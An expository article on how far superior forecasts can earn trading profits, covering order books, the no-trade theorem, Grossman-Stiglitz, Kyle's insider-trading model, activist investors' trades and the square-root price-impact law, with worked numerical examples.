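# Limits on trading profits from superior prediction in financial markets

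## How a better forecast earns money, and who pays

A trader who can predict the price of a share, bond or currency better than other people can profit by buying before it rises or selling before it falls. Economists have studied the limits on these profits for more than fifty years, partly because the same limits determine how accurate market prices can become. Their central finding is that the profit depends on other people as much as on the forecast. The trader has to find someone willing to sell for too little or pay too much, and such people trade only limited amounts.

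A trader's *edge* is the price change that the trader correctly expects and the market price does not yet reflect. An *informed trader* has a better forecast of an asset's value than the market price, whether from private facts or better reasoning about public ones. A *liquidity trader* trades for some other reason, such as to raise cash or reduce risk. The "noise trader" in many models plays the same role.

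### The order book

More than half of today's financial markets use a limit order book, according to *Profit equitably* (2021), a study of market makers. The book lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell one asset, sorted by price. Traders who can wait post a limit order, giving a quantity and the worst price they will accept. Traders who want to trade at once send a market order, which the exchange matches with the best-priced offer on the other side, then the next best, and so on. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take. The bid–ask spread is the gap between the two, and depth is the quantity available at or near those prices.

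*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The best bid is $24.062 and the best ask is $24.069. A trader orders 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08 each and gets 1,000 at $24.069, 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. No one else is selling within the limit, so the order for the remaining 300 shares stays in the book as the new best bid, at $24.08. The best ask is now $24.09. The buyer paid more for the later shares than for the earlier ones, and the order raised both the best bid and the best ask. Such a change in price, caused by a trader's own orders, is called price impact.

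Now suppose that sellers are offering shares in some company at three prices, and that a trader knows the price will settle at $50.10.

| Shares on offer | Price | Gain per share at $50.10 | Gain on the whole lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $50.01 | $0.09 | $90 |
| 2,000 | $50.05 | $0.05 | $100 |
| 5,000 | $50.20 | −$0.10 | −$500 |

The first two lots, 3,000 shares in total, cost $150,110 and will be worth $150,300, a profit of $190. Each share in the third lot costs more than it will be worth, and a trader who bought all 8,000 shares would lose $310. The best decision is to buy only the first 3,000 shares, however much money the trader has.

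Greater certainty does not raise the expected profit. A trader who thinks the price is equally likely to end at $49.60 or $50.60 also expects $50.10 on average, and would buy the same 3,000 shares and expect the same $190 profit. Being sure of $50.10 removes the risk but does not put more shares on sale below that price. A larger edge would raise the profit. If the price were going to settle at $50.30, all 8,000 shares would be worth buying and the profit would be $1,290. More sellers would also raise it, since with ten times as many shares on offer at the same prices, the $50.10 forecast would earn $1,900. A skilled forecaster can find larger edges but cannot change how many people want to sell.

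The $190 is the profit from the order book at one moment, but the book refills as new orders arrive. *Characterizing limit order books in call auctions of a stock market* (2024) lists resiliency, the speed at which the spread returns to its usual width after a trade, as a standard measure alongside spread and depth. If new sellers offer shares at $50.05 an hour later, the trader can buy again, so the day's profit depends on how many such sellers arrive before the price reaches $50.10.

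Many of the offers in a book belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Say the 1,000 shares at $50.01 came from a market maker that was also bidding $49.99. It makes two cents whenever one customer sells it a share and another buys one. The informed trader's purchase costs it $90, because replacing the shares will cost $50.10 each. It needs 4,500 round trips to earn that back. Economists call this kind of loss adverse selection, because the better-informed customers choose when to trade. The investment analyst Jack Treynor wrote in *The Only Game in Town* (Treynor 1995, a reprint of a 1971 article) that the market maker must impose a spread to survive. Through that spread, customers who trade for ordinary reasons repay the market maker's $90 loss a cent or two at a time.

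### Why every trading gain needs a loser

Treynor also thought that investors trade too much because they confuse market gains with trading gains. When the whole stock market rises 8% in a year, everyone who holds shares gains and nobody has to lose. But in the example, the share was going to reach $50.10 with or without the purchase, which only changed who owned 3,000 of the shares when the price rose. The sellers would have made the buyer's $190 themselves if they had waited.

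Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, applied this accounting to a whole market. He defined passive investors as those who hold every security in proportion to its share of the market's total value, and active investors as everyone else. Before costs, passive investors earn the market return. That return is the weighted average of the two groups' returns, so active investors as a group must earn it too. Active investors spend more on research and trading, so after costs the average actively managed dollar earns less than the average passively managed one.

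Some active investors can still beat the market, but only at the expense of other active investors, which limits how much money can earn above-market returns at once. Suppose a $100 billion market returns 8%, and $40 billion of it is invested passively. If skilled traders manage $6 billion and earn 18%, they beat the market by $600 million, and the other $54 billion of active money earns about 6.9%, a shortfall its owners might not notice. If the skilled traders managed $30 billion and still earned 18%, the remaining $30 billion would have to lose 2% in a year when the market rose 8%. Its owners would then have good reason to switch to an index fund, which simply holds the market, and if they all did, the skilled traders would have no one left to profit from.

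Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, pointed out that Sharpe's equality overlooks changes in the market itself. Companies issue shares and buy them back, and index providers add and drop companies, so even passive investors have to trade. When a company joins an index, the funds that track the index all buy it at about the same time and push up the price, and active traders who bought earlier can sell to them. Newly listed shares are sold on average for less than they fetch once trading begins, and informed investors ask for more of the underpriced ones and skip the overpriced ones. Active investors as a group can therefore beat passive investors before fees. Pedersen has an interest in this conclusion as a principal at AQR, an active investment manager, but the reasoning holds. It adds index funds to the list of possible losers, though someone must still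 lose for active investors to gain.

People who lose money to better forecasters may still have good reasons to trade. Harris (2015) observes in *Trading and Electronic Markets* that many people get something besides profit from a trade. Savers and borrowers move money between the present and the future, companies shed risks, and gamblers get excitement and stories to tell. A family that sells shares to buy a house may gladly give up a few cents a share to have the cash today. Harris also concludes that well-informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another, so they need counterparties who trade for these other reasons.

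### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) showed in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that without such counterparties, trade stops and a better forecast earns nothing.

The intuition is short. A buyer will pay $50 for a share only if she thinks it is worth more than $50, even after allowing for the fact that its owner is willing to sell. The owner knows this. Her offer is therefore evidence that the share is worth more than $50, and he keeps it. The formal result needs four assumptions:

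- No trader likes risk for its own sake. For the strict version of the result, all of them dislike it.
- Before any news arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would benefit some of them and harm none. Nobody still needs cash or wants to get rid of a risk.
- They agree on how to interpret news. They may start with different opinions about what an asset is worth, but they agree on how likely any given report would be if it were worth a lot, and how likely if it were worth little.
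- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that private news arrives and that, in some situation, it becomes common knowledge that all the traders accept a certain trade and at least one of them expects to gain from it. Before the news arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to carry out this trade if that situation arose and otherwise do nothing. Whatever news a trader might hold in that situation, he expects the trade to leave him no worse off. Before he knows his news, he must therefore expect the contract to leave him no worse off, and at least one trader must expect to gain from it. The contract would then have been a beneficial trade that the traders had not made, which contradicts the second assumption.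 Payments under the contract might depend on the news itself as well as on the asset's value. The traders' agreement on how to read news rules out a gain from that dependence, because risk-averse traders who read news the same way have no use for side bets on it.

The assumption about common knowledge is the least familiar, and Milgrom and Stokey gave an example to show how much depends on it. Two traders, Ann and Bob, consider a one-dollar bet that Ann wins if an asset's value turns out to be high and Bob wins if it turns out to be low. One of five possible reports exists, and each trader learns something about which one it is.

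| Report | Chance, with high value | Chance, with low value | What Ann learns | What Bob learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the report is number 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, puts the chance of a high value at two-thirds, and wants to bet. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, puts the chance of a low value at two-thirds, and also wants to bet. A little caution doesn't change this, because Ann can see that Bob would accept on either report 3 or report 4 (where he would put the chance of a low value at five-ninths), so his acceptance doesn't help her work out which report it is.

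Further reasoning leads both Ann and Bob to decline the bet. Bob would refuse on report 1, where a high value is four times as likely as a low one. If Ann learned "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, she would know that the report was 2 and that she would probably lose, so she would refuse. By the same logic, Ann refuses on report 5, and Bob therefore refuses whenever he learns "4 or 5". If Ann learns "3 or 4", she knows that Bob would refuse on report 4, so his acceptance means that the report is 3, where the odds are even. The bet is then worth nothing to her, and she declines if she dislikes risk even slightly. Bob declines for the same reason. The economist Milton Harris named this result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

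Prices can still move when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey proved that when the market reopens after the news, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything the traders jointly know. In any equilibrium, each trader learns so much from the price change that his own private news adds nothing. Under these assumptions, a trader cannot profit from private news, because any attempt to use it reveals it. Earlier writers had supposed that one person with private news could profit by being too small for the market to notice.

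### What restores trade

People trade in great volume, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice, and who pays the informed trader depends on which one fails.

People's needs keep changing, which breaks the assumption that all the useful trades have already happened. Someone who loses a job may have to sell shares, and an exporter who expects to be paid in euros may give up a little expected profit to fix the exchange rate today. Informed traders can find counterparties because an order from a person who needs cash looks the same as an order from a person with bad news, so anyone willing to trade with the first risks trading with the second. But such needs may not explain enough of the trading. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, noted that sudden needs for money explain selling better than buying. They also doubted that many people hedge with single shares, since other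 shares carry nearly the same risks. Hedging makes more sense as a reason to trade currencies or whole stock indexes.

In *Noise*, Fischer Black (1986), an economist then at Goldman Sachs, preferred mistaken beliefs as the explanation. He argued that people trade on noise as if it were information, either because they enjoy trading or because they cannot tell the two apart. Without these noise traders, he thought, there would be very little trading in the shares of individual companies. Informed traders take bigger positions and spend more on research when there are more noise traders, and have to cut back when noise traders do. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, identified one such mistake. A trader naturally assumes that the person on the other side is a random investor, when that person comes from the much smaller group of investors who currently have a reason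 to trade.

Ann and Bob's chain of reasoning is also longer than most people can manage, and AI traders have trouble with it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents in a prediction market, where traders bet on the answer to a question. The agents struggled to reason about one another as the setting became more complex, which made prices less accurate. One of the hardest settings was a version of a well-known logic puzzle whose solution was almost certainly in their training data. So replacing human traders with AI agents would not automatically produce the market described in the no-trade theorem.

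Professional fund managers are another, stranger source of losses. Sometimes a manager who has researched the market finds nothing worth buying and should do nothing. Dow and Gorton (1994), in *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, showed that when clients cannot tell this apart from idleness, some managers will trade just to look busy. In their model, this pointless trading can be large compared with the volume of hedging, even though everyone is rational.

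All of these people lose on average. An old argument holds that irrational traders should therefore eventually run out of money and leave the market. This applies more to gamblers than to families selling shares to pay for a house, since new families do so every year. In their 2006 survey, Dow and Gorton still listed who the noise traders are, and how they are able to persist, as topics for research.

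### Why prices cannot reflect every forecast

Liquidity traders make it possible for a forecast to earn money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that forecasts must earn money because research is costly. If prices reflected every forecast perfectly, anyone who paid for research could stop, read the forecast off the price, and do just as well. Everyone would stop, prices would then contain no research, and the first person to resume it would make a profit. Neither situation can last, so prices have to be wrong by enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

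Their model makes "enough" precise. A share pays an amount *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Any trader can pay a cost *c* to observe *θ*, the forecastable part, and nobody can observe *ε*. Traders who do not pay see only the price and try to work out *θ* from it. They cannot do this exactly, because the supply of shares also varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or merely few shares for sale. The random supply plays the part of the liquidity traders. People buy the forecast until it is no longer worth its cost, and their equilibrium condition implies that, at that point, the variance of *θ* that remains hidden from someone who sees only the price is

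*σ*² × (e^(2*ac*) − 1)

where *σ*² is the variance of *ε* and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. This hidden variation is the edge left for those who paid.

Suppose 2*ac* is 0.1 and *σ*, the typical size of the unforecastable part of the payoff, is $2. The edge left in the price is then typically about 65 cents a share. If a new method at the same cost cuts *σ* to $1 by explaining more of the payoff, the edge falls to about 32 cents. Traders with a more reliable forecast place larger orders, which push the price closer to *θ*, so everyone else can infer more of the forecast from the price without paying for it.

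The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because, as Grossman and Stiglitz showed, its two effects cancel exactly: more noise makes forecasting more profitable, which attracts more forecasters. In their equations, doubling the typical swing in random supply doubles the share of traders who buy the forecast, as long as some traders still go without it. As the forecast approaches perfection, both that share and the volume of trade fall toward zero.

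These results assume that anyone can buy the same forecast and that each trader ignores the effect of his own orders on the price. In 1985, Albert Kyle instead modelled a trader who is the only one with the forecast and who knows that his buying raises the price.

The first assumption may suit AI forecasting well, since many traders can buy similar software and run it on the same public records. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models this case. In the model, extra computing power is valuable to a trader only for what it reveals beyond the price and the trader's own private information. Shimao then simulated markets in which neural networks made the forecasts. As more of the other traders upgraded from a small network to a large one, the benefit of upgrading fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. I would not expect real markets to match the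 44%, since these figures come from simulations and average only three training runs, but the decline agrees with Grossman and Stiglitz's theoretical result.

Better forecasting software does not give families new reasons to sell their shares or exporters more euros to hedge. How far can trading profits grow when forecasts improve but the losing side does not trade more?

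## What an informed trader can earn in Kyle's model

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled a single trader who knows exactly what a share is worth. With one round of trading, the trader's expected profit is half the typical surprise in the share's value, multiplied by the typical imbalance between liquidity traders' buying and selling. So even a trader with a perfect forecast can earn only a limited amount.

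### One round of trading

Everyone starts with the same estimate of the share's value, *p*₀. The true value, *v*, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that estimate, with standard deviation *σ*ᵥ. Three kinds of people then trade:

- The informed trader learns *v* and orders *x* shares. A negative *x* is a sale.
- Liquidity traders place orders that add up to *u* shares. On average *u* is zero, its standard deviation is *σ*ᵤ, and it has nothing to do with *v*.
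- Market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*, and fill the whole of it at one price. They care only about average profit and compete with one another, so they set the price equal to the value they expect after seeing the total, and break even on average.

The informed trader has to place the order before seeing *u* or the price.

To solve the model, suppose that market makers raise the price by a fixed amount *λ* for each share of net buying, so that the price is *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*). Since *u* averages zero, the informed trader expects to pay *p*₀ + *λx* per share and to make a profit of

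(*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*) × *x*

With a larger order, the trader gains on more shares but pays a higher price for all of them. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives the best order, *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2*λ*). The coefficient *β* = 1/(2*λ*) is the number of shares ordered per dollar of edge.

Market makers know that the trader reasons this way. For normally distributed quantities, their best estimate of *v* rises with each share of net buying by the covariance of value and order flow divided by the variance of order flow:

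*λ* = *βσ*ᵥ² / (*β*²*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ᵤ²)

Substituting *β* = 1/(2*λ*) and solving gives *λ* = *σ*ᵥ/(2*σ*ᵤ) and *β* = *σ*ᵤ/*σ*ᵥ. A trader who knows *v* expects to earn (*v* − *p*₀)²/(4*λ*), which averages *σ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ/2 over all possible values of *v*. Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which the order and the price follow linear rules.

Now suppose that the share starts at $50, *σ*ᵥ is $5 and *σ*ᵤ is 100,000 shares. Price impact is then $2.50 per 100,000 shares, the trader orders 20,000 shares for each dollar of edge, and the expected profit is $250,000. If the trader learns that the share is worth $55, the choices look like this:

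| Shares ordered | Expected price | Gain per share | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | $51.25 | $3.75 | $187,500 |
| 100,000 | $52.50 | $2.50 | $250,000 |
| 150,000 | $53.75 | $1.25 | $187,500 |
| 200,000 | $55.00 | $0.00 | $0 |

An order for 200,000 shares would move the price to the true value and earn nothing. The trader therefore orders only 100,000, which on average moves the price halfway. Because the trader holds back, market makers learn only part of what the trader knows. The informed trader's typical order is 100,000 shares, the same as the liquidity traders' typical imbalance, so each accounts for half the variation in order flow. After the trade, the variance of the true value around the price is half what it was, and the typical pricing error has fallen from $5 to about $3.54.

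Market makers break even, so the informed trader's $250,000 comes from liquidity traders, who lose it by moving the price against themselves. When they are net buyers of 100,000 shares, they push the price up by $2.50 and pay the higher price, even though their orders carry no information about the stock's value.

The formula depends on the imbalance in liquidity traders' orders, not their total volume. If 10,000 liquidity traders each buy or sell 1,000 shares on the toss of a coin, they trade 10 million shares, but most of the orders cancel out and the typical imbalance is 100,000 shares. The informed trader's $250,000 profit then costs them an average of 2.5 cents a share. With four times as many liquidity traders, the typical imbalance and the informed trader's profit would only double.

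In this model, prices are equally accurate whatever the size of the imbalance. If *σ*ᵤ doubles, price impact halves and the informed trader orders twice as much, so prices still reveal half of the information.

### What a better forecast adds

Kyle's trader knows the value exactly, but the same algebra works for an imperfect forecast. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the forecast and the true value, from 0 for a useless forecast to 1 for a perfect one. The forecast then varies around $50 with a standard deviation of *ρσ*ᵥ. Nobody can predict the rest of the variation in value, which averages zero whatever the trader orders. The trader and the market makers can therefore treat the forecast as the value, and the trader's expected profit becomes *ρσ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ/2.

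| Correlation *ρ* | Share of variance forecast | Price impact of 100,000 shares | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | $0.25 | $25,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $1.25 | $125,000 |
| 0.9 | 81% | $2.25 | $225,000 |
| 1.0 | 100% | $2.50 | $250,000 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the variance that the trader can forecast but only doubles the profit. A trader already at 0.9 can gain only another 11%. A trader whose forecast explains just 1% of the variance earns a tenth of what a perfect forecast would bring.

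The typical order is 100,000 shares in every row. A trader who forecasts better finds larger edges, but market makers who know how good the trader's forecasts are raise price impact in proportion, so the trader buys fewer shares per dollar of edge.

This result changes if the trader improves in secret. Suppose the trader's forecast has become perfect, but market makers still believe that *ρ* is 0.5 and set a price impact of $1.25 per 100,000 shares. The trader's expected profit is then $500,000, four times the old figure. Liquidity traders lose $125,000 of that, and market makers lose the other $375,000. Market makers who lose that much on an average day will raise their price impact before long, and the profit will fall towards $250,000.

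### Hiding among liquidity traders

An informed trader can earn more by spreading orders over the day than by placing a single order. Kyle extended the model to many rounds of trading and then let the time between rounds shrink to zero. In this version, *σ*ᵤ is now the typical imbalance in liquidity traders' orders over the whole day. The expected profit is *σ*ᵥ*σ*ᵤ, double the one-round profit, or $500,000 in the example. Price impact also doubles, to $5 per 100,000 shares, and the price reaches the true value by the close.

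The $500,000 has two equal parts. The first comes from the gap between the opening price and the true value. A trader who knows that the share is worth $55 buys the first shares near $50 and the last ones near $55, instead of paying the final price for all of them. Averaged over all possible values, this earns $250,000. The other $250,000 comes from liquidity traders, whose orders keep moving the price away from the path it would otherwise follow during the day. The informed trader sells when they push it too high and buys when they push it too low. Even a trader who learns that the opening price of $50 is exactly right can expect to earn this second part, whereas in the one-round model that trader would earn nothing.

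Gradual trading also hides the informed trader. If the share opens at $50 and is worth $55, the trader buys about 100,000 shares over the day on average. In a trading day of six and a half hours, that is roughly 256 shares a minute, too few to stand out against the liquidity traders' typical one-minute imbalance of about 5,000 shares. Over the whole day, the liquidity traders' buying and selling largely cancel out while the informed purchases add up, so the informed trader's total is about the same size as the liquidity traders' typical net imbalance. Only the informed trader knows where the price will end, and its movements seem random to market makers.

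*Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) extends this version of the model to asset values that do not follow a bell curve. The informed trader still never places a single large order.

The trader could profit by moving the price one way and then trading the other way if market makers offered more depth in the afternoon than in the morning. The trader could push the price up with a small purchase in the morning, sell in the afternoon with less effect on the price, and repeat this at any scale. If depth were going to fall, the trader would trade on all the private information before it did, and the price would then have no reason to move. Kyle showed that only constant depth rules out both cases.

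### When market makers are unsure whether anyone is informed

Kyle's market makers know that they face an informed trader. Çetin and Lin (2026), in *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation*, studied a market in which the market makers know only the probability that an informed trader is present. The market makers post offers in a limit order book before any orders arrive. Liquidity traders trade first, and an informed trader, if there is one, trades against the remaining offers.

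In their simplest example, an asset has two equally likely values, set here at $45 and $55 to match the example above. If market makers are certain that an informed trader is present, they will buy only at $45 and sell only at $55, so the bid–ask spread is $10. In general, the spread is $10 multiplied by the probability they assign to an informed trader being present, so a 10% chance gives a spread of $1.

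The informed trader earns more when market makers doubt that anyone is informed. With *σ*ᵤ at 100,000 shares, Çetin and Lin's formula gives an expected profit of about $399,000 when market makers are certain that someone is informed and about $833,000 when they put the chance at 10%. (These figures are not comparable with Kyle's $250,000, because the order book works differently.) When market makers are certain, the trader profits only from shares that liquidity traders have just traded at the wrong end of the spread. When they have doubts, the book also contains shares for sale between $50.50 and $55.

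The $833,000 is the profit on a day when the trader is present. If the trader is present one day in ten, the average over all days is about $83,000. The trader cannot collect the larger sum every day, because market makers would revise the odds that the trader is present. Çetin and Lin take these odds as given and do not let the trader choose when to appear. Their numerical results show the same advantage for other distributions of the asset's value and for several informed traders.

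### Activist investors and the standard measures

Informed traders seldom publish their trades, but a US disclosure rule has forced some to. In the period researchers studied, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a public company's shares and wanted to influence its management had ten days to file a Schedule 13D. This form lists the date, price and size of each of the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. During those days, the investor knew that an activist was about to press for changes at the company, which was valuable information the market did not have.

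Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, used these forms to test whether standard measures of adverse selection detect informed trading. The final sample had 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010, according to Jadhav's (2016) digest of the article. An earlier version, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012), covered 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010 and described the trading in detail.

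The activists' information had value. In the earlier sample, the share price rose about 7% more than the market in the 60 days before the filing and another 3% or so around the filing. In the group of companies with a typical market value of $404 million, an activist with a $30 million stake gained $1.13 million on average. About half of that came from purchases during the 60 days and the rest from shares the activist already owned.

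The activists traded on only about one day in three, but on those days their orders made up around a quarter of all trading in the share. In 2012, for example, Icahn Capital bought 49 million shares of Chesapeake Energy. It bought on 18 days at an average of $15.70, and the price averaged $17.52 in the month after the filing. Collin-Dufresne and Fos put the gain on the whole stake at about $92 million.

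Kyle's formula suggests that price impact should be higher when an informed trader is active, but Collin-Dufresne and Fos found it almost 30% lower on days when activists traded. They estimated this impact, *λ*, for each share and day by comparing price changes over five minutes with net buying in the same five minutes. Other measures of trading costs, including the bid–ask spread, were lower too. Yet the activists' buying does seem to have moved prices. In the final sample, the shares beat the market by an average of 0.64% on days when activists bought and fell behind it by 0.04% on days when they did not.

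Two habits of the activists help to explain this. First, they were more likely to buy on days when trading was heavy and prices were falling across the whole stock market. One investor's purchases of one company's shares could hardly have caused either, so the activists were probably responding to easy trading conditions, and perhaps also creating them. Under Kyle's formula they should behave this way, since *λ* falls when *σ*ᵤ rises.

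Second, activists often bought with limit orders, especially before they reached 5%, as Fos explained in a summary of the research. A buyer who waits for a seller in this way receives the spread instead of paying it. The usual software classifies trades by which side was in a hurry, so it often labels such a purchase as a sale. A measure built on those labels can count an activist's buying as selling pressure.

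Activists are unusual among informed traders because their information is about their own future actions, nobody else is likely to announce it first, and they can wait weeks for a good day to trade. A trader who has predicted tomorrow's earnings report must trade before it comes out, and Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggested that the standard measures may work better for such short-lived information.

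Other researchers have found similar problems with detecting informed trading, and some partial remedies. PIN, a popular measure, estimates the probability that a trade comes from an informed trader, but Duarte, Hu and Young (2017) found that it identifies the arrival of private information no better than checking whether trading volume is above average. Back, Crotty and Li (2018), in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, showed that when the informed trader chooses orders optimally, an observer needs both price changes and order flow to tell how much private information there is. Option prices may also help. A share's price becomes about 10% less volatile when an activist files, and Collin-Dufresne, Fos and Muravyev (2020), in *Informed Trading in the Stock Market and Option-Price Discovery*, found that option prices already contained information about volatility before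 the filing.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The activists' timing conflicts with Kyle's assumption that liquidity trading is equally heavy at all times. *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) lets liquidity trading vary at random, and both the informed trader and the market makers can see its current level. The informed trader buys more when liquidity trading is heavy, as the activists did, but this timing does not raise the expected profit above Kyle's limit. The expected profit is at most *σ*ᵥ multiplied by the square root of the expected variance of the liquidity traders' total orders, which is what the informed trader would earn from steady liquidity trading with that variance. Market makers know that the informed trader can wait for a better moment, and they set prices accordingly.

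In both models, liquidity traders keep trading no matter how much they lose. If some of them left, *σ*ᵤ would fall, reducing the informed trader's profit.

Real market makers also need some profit to stay in business, as Kyle acknowledged, and those who dislike risk will want to be paid for holding unwanted shares. In the one-round model, a trader facing a given price impact *λ* earns *σ*ᵥ²/(4*λ*) on average. If market makers set the price impact 50% above the break-even level, the trader's profit in the example would fall from $250,000 to about $167,000.

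*Strategic Insider Trading Equilibrium with a non-fiduciary market maker* (Aase and Øksendal, 2019) gives the market maker the power to add a margin that grows with the order imbalance. Even with a moderate margin, the market maker can earn more than the perfectly informed trader. A regulator has to cap price volatility in the model, because the liquidity traders would otherwise pay any margin. When market makers have this power, liquidity traders' losses are a poor guide to the value of a forecast, since much of the money may go to the market maker.

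The assumption of a single informed trader matters a great deal, because rivals with the same forecast would have less reason to hold back.

The trader in Kyle's model also knows exactly when the true value will become public. Waiting is risky if the news could come at any moment, a case Collin-Dufresne and Fos also solved. Suppose the announcement takes one day on average and is equally likely to come at any moment, however long the trader has already waited. With the same $5 and 100,000 shares a day, their formula gives an expected profit of about $354,000, compared with $500,000 when the trader knows the deadline. The trader trades faster at first, but the price never quite reaches the true value, and on average a third of the original variance remains when the news arrives.

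A more general objection is that these models assume everyone knows too much. The market makers have to know *σ*ᵥ, *σ*ᵤ and the informed trader's strategy, and the trader has to know how they will respond. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Farmer doubted that real traders come close to this, and wrote that his own firm's trading was "rarely, if ever, optimal". If market makers misjudge the quality of a forecast, the trader's profit can double until they correct the mistake, as the example of secret improvement showed. The trader also has to estimate price impact from past trades, and Kyle's straight-line rule may not describe it well for large orders.

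## Measured price impact and the largest worthwhile position

In Kyle's one-round model, an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets, researchers find that price impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order must be about four times as large to move the price twice as far. One can use this relation to calculate, in dollars, how much a trader with a given edge should buy and how much the trade can earn.

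Investors rarely send a large order to the market all at once. They split it into many small orders over minutes, hours or days, and researchers call the whole sequence a metaorder. According to the square-root law, a metaorder of size *Q* moves the price on average by about

*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)

where *V* is the volume that the whole market trades in a day, *σ* is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change, in percent), and *Y* is a constant near 1.

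For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, a volatility of 2% and a *Y* of 1, buying $10 million, or 1% of the day's volume, pushes the price up by about 0.2%, and buying $40 million pushes it up by 0.4%. Small orders therefore cost more than people might expect. Bouchaud (2022), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, recalls that in the 1980s people thought an order for 2% of a day's volume might move the price by 0.01%, whereas the formula gives 0.28% for this share.

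The formula has no term for how fast an order is executed. Over a longer period more shares trade, but the price also tends to move further, and the two effects cancel. A $10 million order should have about the same impact whether the buyer takes an hour or a day to fill it.

### How well the law holds

Most of the early evidence came from the records of individual firms, which are not a random sample of traders. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) lists 14 such results for shares, futures, options and bitcoin. The exponents range from 0.4 to 0.7, where 0.5 is a square root and 1 would be Kyle's straight line.

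Sato and Kanazawa avoided the sampling problem by using a record of every order from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019. They counted consecutive market orders from one account in one direction on one day as a metaorder, and kept those that took more than a minute. They had 2,299 samples, each with over 100,000 metaorders in one share. A company counts twice if it had enough orders both before and after the exchange changed its trading system in 2015. The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated price changes with an exponent of exactly 0.5 and estimated the exponent in the same way, the average was also 0.489 and the standard deviation was 0.062. Sampling error therefore accounts for the gap from 0.5 and for nearly all the variation between shares.

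Sato and Kanazawa repeated the measurement for 1,293 pairings of an active trader with a share. The average exponent was 0.493, and the spread was again about what sampling error would produce. The curve seems to have the same shape for traders with very different strategies, though their costs may differ. *Y* averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.50 across these pairings. Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the day's highest price minus its lowest, which for a random walk averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the day's price change. If they had used the standard deviation, which is more usual, their 0.84 would be about 1.3.

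Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares using 178 trading days of Nasdaq order data from December 2024 to August 2025. The data do not identify traders, so Vasaikar inferred metaorders from stretches of at least a minute in which buying or selling clearly dominated. The main estimate uses 1,012 of these from the first 20 days. The estimated exponent is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out a linear relationship but is too wide to establish a square root. *Y* was 0.69, and weekly re-estimates over the following months ranged from 0.63 to 1.01. Vasaikar also reports a corrected value of 0.34, because a stretch of buying usually mixes several people's orders, which inflates *Y*. The Apple study is much weaker evidence than the Tokyo survey because it measures how the price moves when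 buyers outnumber sellers, which is not quite the effect of one buyer's order.

The square-root law has limits for both very small and very large orders. Lillo (2021), in *Order flow and price formation*, reports that impact is closer to linear for orders below about 0.05% of daily volume. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, write that the evidence covers orders of up to about 10% of a day's volume. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, found in the Tokyo data that impact levels off after a metaorder's first 50 or so small orders. This does not mean that very large orders are cheap for anyone who wants to place one, because traders may buy so much only when unusually many shares are on offer.

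The law also describes an average, and Lillo notes that ordinary price movements during a metaorder are much larger than its average impact. The $10 million purchase adds 0.2% to the price on a day when the price may easily rise or fall by 2% for other reasons. A trader would need about 400 such purchases for the average effect to reach two standard errors.

### How much to buy

Suppose a trader has an edge of *α*, in percent of the price, and will later sell the whole position at the forecast price without cost. While the trader buys, the price climbs along the square-root curve, so the average share costs less than the last one. For a square root, the average impact is two-thirds of the final impact, a ratio that Said (2022), in *Market Impact*, makes the basis of a whole theory of the law. The expected profit is

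*αQ* − (2/3) × *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*) × *Q*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *α* = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*). The trader should keep buying until the price reaches the forecast, just like the buyer in the order-book example who took every lot priced below $50.10. The best size is therefore

*Q*\* = *V*(*α*/(*Yσ*))²

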